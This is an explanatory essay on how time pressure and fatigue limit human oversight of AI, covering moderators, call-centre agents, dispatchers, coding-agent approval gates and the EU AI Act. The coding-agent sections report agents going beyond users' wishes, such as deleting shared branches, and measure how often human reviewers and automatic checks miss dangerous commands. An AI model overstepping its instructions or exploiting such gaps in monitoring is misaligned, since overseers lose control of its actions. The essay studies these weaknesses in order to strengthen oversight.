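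Meta began to deploy more advanced AI moderation in early 2026, and Social Media Today reports that Meta had already outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI systems. TikTok's EU staff is 41% smaller than the figure reported in October 2024, although the company added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. It puts Meta's enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Precision does not count the violations Meta missed, which it estimates from samples of what users see. In March, Meta said it would start using AI for those estimates too. If that AI overlooks some of the same violations as the AI that removes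 them, those violations will not appear in either the precision figures or the estimates of misses.

Human moderators already deal with a different mix of posts than software does. In the first half of 2025, bullying, hateful conduct, and violence and incitement made up 4% of the posts that Facebook's software removed by itself in the EU, but half of the other removals. Whether a post belongs in one of these categories often depends on who is speaking and to whom. That is seldom true of spam, which made up more than half of the automatic removals.

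A change in the mix of clear items and toss-ups affects both time and accuracy. If a queue has 900 clear items that need 30 seconds each and 100 toss-ups that need 130 seconds each, the average is 40 seconds. If AI takes over 800 of the clear items, the average for the remaining 200 is 80 seconds, and half of them are toss-ups. Even careful moderators and auditors would then agree only 75% of the time, because they would agree on the clear items but on only half of the toss-ups. An employer who kept the old targets would be asking moderators to decide in half the time they need, with an accuracy that nobody could reach.

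These numbers are invented. A platform could also avoid the problem by letting AI decide the toss-ups as well. Automation can also spare moderators some of the worst material. Burke and Gray often had to delete copies of the same horrific images, and users uploaded the video of the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand more than 1.5 million times. Software that recognises copies can remove them without anyone watching them again.

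The platforms' reports do not describe what moderators think of the new queue, or whether their targets have changed. The closest account is Zaicev's, from before the shift to AI. He initially had six to eight minutes for each difficult item, with time left over to use the office library or gym, but later had 82 seconds per item.

Tonneau and colleagues estimated what a better-staffed queue could achieve. The AI systems they tested could not separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones well enough to act alone. GPT-5.1, for instance, caught most hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, though people's disagreement about the labels would limit their scores too. But the specialised classifiers ranked tweets well, placing about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. Even there, only about one tweet in 20 would be hateful, and people tend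 to miss more when they are looking for something fairly rare.

In a simulation, people reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, with priority for those that were spreading. As many moderators as Twitter had reported would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. Roughly 1,000 moderators achieved fairly good results in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers assumed that review was slower and more expensive than it probably is on platforms, so that budget would pay for more careful decisions than Gray's 30 to 60 seconds allowed.

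## Call-centre agents, emergency dispatchers and their supervisors

Someone who answers phones has a caller waiting for a reply, whereas a moderator can leave a post in the queue for a while. Call-centre workers oversee AI in three jobs. An agent reads the system's suggestions while talking to a customer and decides which to use. A supervisor reviews finished calls, usually only a few of them. In newer systems, workers monitor AI conversations with customers and take over when one goes wrong, often while serving other customers themselves.

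### Why time for checking disappears

Suppose ten agents share a queue of 90 calls an hour, and the average call takes six minutes. That makes 540 minutes of work an hour, and the agents have 600 minutes between them, so they are busy 90% of the time. If they spend an extra 30 seconds on each call checking what an AI system suggests, the work rises to 585 minutes. That still fits within the hour, but the average caller's wait rises from about four minutes to about 24.

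The wait grows so much because calls arrive irregularly. When several come in together, a queue forms, and the agents can clear it only with their spare time. The checks cut their combined spare time from 60 minutes an hour to 15.

These waits come from the Erlang C formula, which bears the name of Agner Krarup Erlang, who modelled the calls reaching Copenhagen's telephone exchange. Let λ be the number of calls per hour, μ the number one agent can finish in an hour, and N the number of agents. The workload is a = λ/μ, and agents are busy for a share ρ = a/N of their time. The probability that a caller has to wait is

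C = B / (S + B),

where B = (a^N / N!) / (1 − ρ) and S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)!. The average wait is then

C / (Nμ − λ).

Without checks, each agent can finish ten calls an hour and C is 0.67. The team could handle ten more calls an hour than it receives, so the average wait is 0.67/10 of an hour, or four minutes. With checks, C rises to 0.91 and the spare capacity falls to 2.3 calls an hour.

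| Checking time per call | Agents | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 4 minutes |
| 15 seconds | 10 | 94% | 8 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 97.5% | 24 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 30 seconds | 11 | 89% | 3 minutes |

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that call lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few very long ones), and that any free agent can take the next call. It also assumes that nobody hangs up and that the busy period lasts long enough for the queue to settle. In practice, some callers hang up, which shortens the wait for everyone else, and a rush that lasts an hour would end before the average wait reached 24 minutes. With 70 calls an hour instead of 90, the same checks would lengthen the average wait only from 27 seconds to 52.

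As the last row shows, an employer could solve the problem by hiring one more agent. Without that agent, the people answering calls are under pressure to shorten them. They can't hang up on a customer halfway through, but they can skip a check without the customer noticing.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers have even less time to weigh a machine's advice. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description, send an ambulance and explain how to give chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software meant to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, with six weeks' training in handling such calls.

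Every second during a call, the software used the words spoken so far to estimate the likelihood of a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded the time. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

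Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed.

| Measure | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Blomberg and colleagues emphasise the software's higher hit rate. But in the standard model of signal detection, the hit and false-alarm rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the dispatchers. On that measure, the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other emergencies. The software caught more arrests because its threshold for raising an alarm was lower.

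The alerts made little difference to how often or how quickly cardiac arrests were recognised. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5% of 336 when it was hidden, and the gap was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds earlier.

The trial had little room to show a benefit. It compared only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. The researchers had sized the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible from that starting point. By a rough calculation, the results fit anything from a two-point loss to a seven-point gain. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts what to listen for, which would have helped them on the calls where the alert was hidden.

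Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 arrests with the alert on their screens. One likely reason is that more than four-fifths of the alerts were false. The trial displayed only about five a day across the whole centre, so if alert fatigue was a cause, it came more from how often the alerts were wrong than from how many there were. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could therefore check it only against their own impression of the call. An explanation might have helped, but the dispatcher would have had to read it while talking to a frightened caller. Blomberg and colleagues also regret not giving dispatchers more training in using the alerts.

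If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across the two groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients whose hearts had not stopped, or 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That is only 2.7% more ambulances sent out with lights and sirens, which a health service might accept. But a dispatcher in the middle of a call is badly placed to make that choice about how to use ambulances.

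Services whose dispatchers recognise fewer cardiac arrests may have more to gain. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls*, a review of 16 observational studies, found that dispatchers recognised a median of 73.9% of arrests, with individual studies ranging from 14.1% to 96.9%. The range is partly due to the studies defining recognition differently.

### Decisions late in a shift

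Medical helplines offer some of the best field evidence on whether people's judgments change over a shift. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covers about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 line. Allan and colleagues found that the odds of a nurse arranging for the caller to see another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. If nurses made such a referral for half of their callers right after a break, they would do so for about 63% ten calls later. The total number of calls or hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference, which suggests that breaks mattered more than the length of the shift.

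A same-day referral is the safest choice for the patient, so these nurses were probably raising more false alarms rather than missing more emergencies. Allan, Farquharson and colleagues (2014), in *Stress in telephone helpline nurses is associated with failures of concentration*, had earlier linked stress to lapses of attention and memory and to more cautious referrals. A tired nurse can avoid a hard decision by passing the caller on, but a tired person checking AI suggestions can avoid one by accepting them, which could lead to more misses.

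A larger analysis, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no such effect. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but this rise alone doesn't show fatigue, because people may call about different problems at night. The study therefore relied on periods when a caller was about equally likely to reach a nurse with a high or a low level of fatigue, and found no evidence that fatigue changed the ratings. This design is stronger because it separates the nurse's state from the kind of call. Neither analysis shows how often the nurses were wrong, since both measured only how cautious they were.

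### Suggestions for customer-support agents

Copenhagen's dispatchers were trained clinicians, whereas many customer-support agents are new to the job. By industry estimates, 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

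The researchers tracked agents before and after they received the assistant and compared them with agents who did not yet have it. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and new agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The developers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained the system, so it may have passed on some of those agents' methods.

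The best agents' chats, by contrast, became no shorter, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The second explanation resembles automation bias, and the pay scheme may have encouraged it. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour and resolution rates made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

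On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received. Those who followed the most in their first month had productivity gains of nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. Following more advice may have caused the larger gains, or the agents who stood to gain most may have chosen to follow more of it. Agents followed more suggestions over time. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though their work got slightly worse, so growing acceptance is weak evidence that an overseer has learned which advice to trust.

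Software failures provided an unplanned test of what agents had learned. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they received it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. The outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers could measure only the length of the chats. Even so, the results showed no sign of the loss of skill reported in the Polish colonoscopy study.

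This is good evidence that assistance can supply knowledge a busy operator lacks. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because speed, resolution rates and satisfaction don't show how many bad suggestions agents caught. A customer may be satisfied with a wrong answer. Workers may also value suggestions mainly for speed. In a survey of chat workers at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), 77% agreed that AI suggestions made them faster, while 64% thought the suggestions were good.

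The software company's agents do not seem to have used the time they saved for checking. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, but agents took on about 15% more per hour. Based on these averages, a typical agent went from about 1.7 open chats at a time to 1.8.

### Reviewing a sample or scoring every call

Supervisors could catch what agents miss, but they see very little of the work. According to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), trained evaluators typically review less than 5% of calls, using a standard list of questions. At the software company, managers met each agent once a week and had time to discuss only a few chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that these managers often just pointed to a weak number, such as long handling times, without explaining how to improve it.

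The emergency call centre in Nashville, Tennessee, shows why reviews are scarce. *LogiDebrief* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centre's staff manually reviewed 3.32% of calls, or about 2,000 to 2,300 a month, and spent an average of 11.5 minutes on each. At that pace, reviewing every call would take at least 11,500 hours a month, enough work for more than 70 full-time reviewers.

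Nashville's call-takers handle more than 80 calls a day, so someone who works 20 days a month takes about 1,600, of which reviewers would hear around 53. If this person makes a serious mistake in one call out of 200, or eight a month, the reviewers have about a 24% chance of hearing at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues built a system to score the calls automatically. With the centre's experts, they broke its manuals into 2,215 requirements and specified when each applies. After a snake bite, for example, the call-taker should tell the caller not to raise the bitten limb, but after other animal bites, to raise it. The system first works out what kind of emergency a call concerns and discards the requirements that don't apply. It then asks a language model a narrow question about each remaining requirement, such as whether the call-taker confirmed the address. Fixed rules combine the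 answers into a report.

On real calls that human reviewers had already scored, the version using GPT-4o achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.3% on complete reports. The same model scored 58.9% with the manuals and examples but not the formal rules. Each report took less than 30 seconds, so call-takers could get feedback right after a call instead of at the end of a shift.

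The system has saved about 84 hours so far, counting 11 minutes for each of the 457 calls it reviewed alone. The researchers estimate a saving of 311.85 hours, which is exactly 11 minutes for each of the 1,701 calls it processed, but people also reviewed 1,244 of those calls.

If the system scored every call in Nashville and about 6% of its reports contained an error, it would produce more than 3,400 faulty reports a month, which is more than the number of calls staff review now. Supervisors would have to choose which reports to check, and would naturally start with those that flagged problems in a call. They would then miss serious mistakes in calls that scored well, unless they also kept listening to a random sample.

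Automatic scoring may also change what supervisors look for, because checking whether an agent greeted a customer or confirmed an address is easier than checking whether the advice was sound. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation* warns that even small disparities in how a model scores different agents can create serious legal and ethical risks, since employers may use the scores in decisions about staff. An agent who receives an unfair score needs a person with the time and authority to correct it.

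### Watching AI talk to customers

Some companies now let AI answer customers directly while a person supervises. Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied this arrangement at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI system that handled some standard problems, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from a two-week period before the experiment began.

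The supervising workers still had customers of their own. Alibaba recognised that they could not watch every AI conversation closely, so a separate algorithm monitored the chats and escalated those at risk. Escalations were technical when the AI couldn't solve the problem and emotional when the customer had become frustrated. Workers could also take over whenever they thought it necessary.

The AI system shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers contacted Taobao again about the same problem, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kinds of chats it handled. Workers maintained the quality of service after technical escalations but were less successful after emotional ones. They also put less effort into the emotional ones, sending fewer messages and doing less to find information or offer solutions. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic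 AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this partly to learned helplessness, with workers trying less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.

Wang and colleagues stress timing. When workers stepped in on their own judgment before a customer became frustrated, they kept up their effort and limited the fall in quality. However, which chats escalated, and when, was not random, so customers who became angry may have had harder problems from the start. The pay scheme may also have mattered. Taobao multiplied workers' pay for ordinary chats by a quality-based bonus, but paid for AI-eligible chats by volume. This can't explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations, but it gave them little financial reason to rescue any AI chat.

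Supervising the AI also helped the workers with their own customers. They switched away from those chats less often, and the customers gave them higher ratings. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality. Ratings are an incomplete measure, since only 17% of chats received one and a polite but wrong answer may still be rated well.

The experiment provides little evidence about watching many AI conversations at once, because the AI system was eligible to handle fewer than 10% of chats. The experiment dates from 2024, and newer systems could probably handle many more. The average chat in the study lasted 7.7 minutes. Someone watching five such chats at once, with no other duties, could give each about a minute and a half. If one needed four minutes of human help, the other four would go unwatched for about half the length of a typical chat. If each chat independently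 had a one-in-five chance of needing help, two or more of the five would need it about a quarter of the time.

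## People who approve the actions of AI agents

A programmer running several coding agents is in much the same position as a worker watching five AI chats. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task, which may take hundreds of actions. Many have an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person allows its next action. That person often has the skill to judge the request, but also has other work to do.

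### What the user sees and what each answer does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some stored only on the programmer's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only those on their own machine.

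At an approval gate, the user sees a command like this before it runs. The user can approve it, which deletes the branches, or reject it and optionally tell the agent what to do instead. Choosing "don't ask again" approves the command and lets similar ones run without a request in future. To answer well, the user has to notice that the command applies to the server and remember whether colleagues still need anything there. A good programmer can do this, but it might take half a minute.

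If four agents each send a request every two minutes, the programmer gets 120 requests an hour. Spending half a minute on each would fill the hour.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post put the figure at 93%. As with doctors' overrides of drug alerts, a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. Many users also choose to get fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off all requests.

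People's habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

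Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support that reading. In 32% of cases, they stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, but in 17% it was because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped in time. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people also had some part in fewer actions on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

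Other developers have given their agents less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial. Among the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The survey ended in October 2025 and relied partly on the researchers' own networks, so today's figures may be quite different. It also measured how often people intervene, which doesn't show how much they notice.

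### Dangerous commands in a paid test

To test what people notice, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic check by an AI model that reviews the agent's actions blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the approval gate with this check as the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams.

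Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

Testers also added very little to the automatic check. The check let 116 of the commands through, and testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

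These testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a programmer whose own database is in danger might read more closely than they did. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if its agents can work without interruption. The company doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so we can't work out how well they told good commands from bad ones.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own settings, so people with riskier projects may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

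The automatic check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The check has to infer from the conversation what the user meant by "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which the user already knows.

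Anthropic therefore wrote that the check is a big improvement for people who skip approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. By this account, the check helps a busy operator but may be worse than an expert evaluator's own review. Neither post measures how many dangerous commands a careful user would catch.

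### Checking an agent's finished code

People have more time when they review finished work than when an agent is waiting for permission. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it passed the automatic tests but contained a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. In the last two, it failed the tests, and a comment explained why.

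Participants could read and edit the code, try their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

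Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the gap exaggerates how much longer they spent looking for the defect. When they succeeded, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they failed. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could easily reward the less successful ones.

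A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the task, but it needs testing with more people.

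### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each request uses up attention, a system might be safer when it sends people fewer of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, then either allows the action or escalates it to a person. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%:

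r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable at the fiftieth review and reaches the floor at the sixty-fifth.

| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
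| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too few actions, its mistakes get through. If it escalates too many, the reviewer is worn out before seeing some of the dangerous ones.

The simulation involved no human reviewers. Turan labelled its 125 actions by hand and assumed the shape of the fatigue curve. Many of the actions were deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and 83 counted as dangerous, a far larger share than a programmer would normally see. Turan therefore claims only the general pattern that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating somewhat fewer, not the exact percentages.

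That pattern depends on the order of the reviews. In the model, an extra review does harm only by using up attention that the reviewer needs for a later dangerous action. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding the others at the end could not make the result worse. Someone checking a batch of proposed changes could work in that order, but an agent that must wait for each answer sends its requests as they come up, so its reviewer can't sort them by risk.

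The curve probably also starts too high, as Turan acknowledges, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, below the 20% floor Turan assumes for an exhausted reviewer. Sending such reviewers fewer requests would help only a little, since they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real people. It would also measure how far people agree on which actions are risky, because Turan measured this with three AI personas. The study would need to plant known dangerous actions at random points in long sessions and record both misses and false alarms. It would also need to separate the effect of many reviews from the effect of long hours, and test whether a break restores performance, which the model leaves out. The dangerous actions should be about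 as rare as in real work, because people miss rare targets more often, and this would require many reviews.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and not only by tiring them. The user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each step, keeping track of the plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and the user's skill fades from lack of practice.

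The results from Anthropic's testers fit this argument's claim about approval fatigue. The claim about lost skill relies mostly on self-reports and research into other kinds of tools, and the colonoscopy studies show that such losses don't always occur.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The evidence on adaptation is mixed so far. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often, but frequent users of agents in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed no more defects than other participants.

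Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The three researchers partly agree, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them.

They propose changes for developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, group related actions into a single review, and let software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and drop targets that reward output alone. Employers could also plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

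Some of these remedies have more support than others. The heart-sound experiment gives little reason to expect people to catch more errors if they record their own view first. Planted errors at least measure misses directly, but employers might have to plant them often to improve attention as well, if a visible failure keeps people alert for only one task. The researchers warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. They also recommend that the overseer not benefit from approving the agent's work, a condition that a programmer using an agent to finish their own project can't meet.

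### Reviewing plans or irreversible actions

Developers are already moving away from requiring approval for every action. Under an approach called graduated autonomy, whether an action needs approval depends on how risky and reversible it is, and developers relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. OpenAI, for instance, designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Users had to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks.

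People could instead review the agent's plan. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and changing it wastes little work because the agent has not yet carried it out. An early review may also catch errors near their source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run.

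But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not show how many harmful plans they catch. A plan can also leave out a detail the user needs to judge it. In Anthropic's example, "Delete old branches" would have looked reasonable to the user whether the agent meant the local branches or the shared ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to accurately describe what the agent would do.

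An agent could also ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. When Anthropic analysed almost a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, the agent would send eight requests for every 1,000 actions, and the user could spend several minutes on each. However, an AI model made these classifications, often with little information about what the agent was doing. A working system would have to classify the actions correctly before they ran.

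Being able to reverse an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 61% of the silent defects unfixed, although every one was in code they could easily edit. Claude Code's automatic check carries a similar risk. It lets the agent edit files within a project freely because programmers can restore earlier versions, which leaves programmers to find any defects later.

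### Automatic checks with a human sample

Some companies have software check all the work and people check only part of it. In case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams used an AI model to estimate how likely each response was to be right. They sent experts the responses it rated unlikely to be right, along with a random sample of those it rated likely to be right.

Claude Code involves people less often. When its automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so most false alarms don't interrupt the user. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

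Random samples are useful for estimating how often common errors occur, but they catch few rare ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the check has the error rates Anthropic measured, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 17 dangerous ones would get through, along with about 99,500 harmless ones. A person who reviewed a random 1% of these at 30 seconds each would need more than eight hours, and would have only about a one-in-six chance of coming across any of the 17, which the agent would already have carried out.

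Sending doubtful cases to people is more efficient if the software can tell which cases are doubtful. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system's mistakes were easier to identify in advance. For a company with 200 tasks a day, the first system would require about 19 more reviews a day, or about three more hours of work if each review takes ten minutes.

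## What the law requires of the human overseer

Most of the developers and employers described so far could decide how much human checking to pay for. In the European Union, the AI Act will limit that freedom for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness may well be high-risk, while a chatbot that answers employees' general questions usually would not be.

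The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to score loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the first amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new timetable, which covers the part of the Act that contains the oversight duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties will apply to the listed sensitive areas from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

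### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. In the bank's case, the provider would have to enable a loan officer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
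- interpret its scores correctly
- ignore, override or reverse a score, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the software, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

Understanding the system and interpreting its scores are kinds of knowledge, and the power to override or stop it is a kind of authority. Awareness of automation bias has some bearing on attention, but no item on the list covers the time an overseer has.

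Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch in making only providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, since the bias also depends on the overseer's motivation and the organisation they work for. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't decide how many applications an overseer has to process each day.

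Warnings may not help much, since students in Skitka's flight simulator study often followed wrong advice from an aid they knew was fallible.

The duty will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case, partly because many decisions have no agreed right answer. If a loan officer accepts a low score and rejects an applicant, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Planted errors would solve part of this problem, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires them.

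### What the deployer must supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The next paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs recorded when an officer opened and closed each case, a regulator could use them to estimate how long reviews took.

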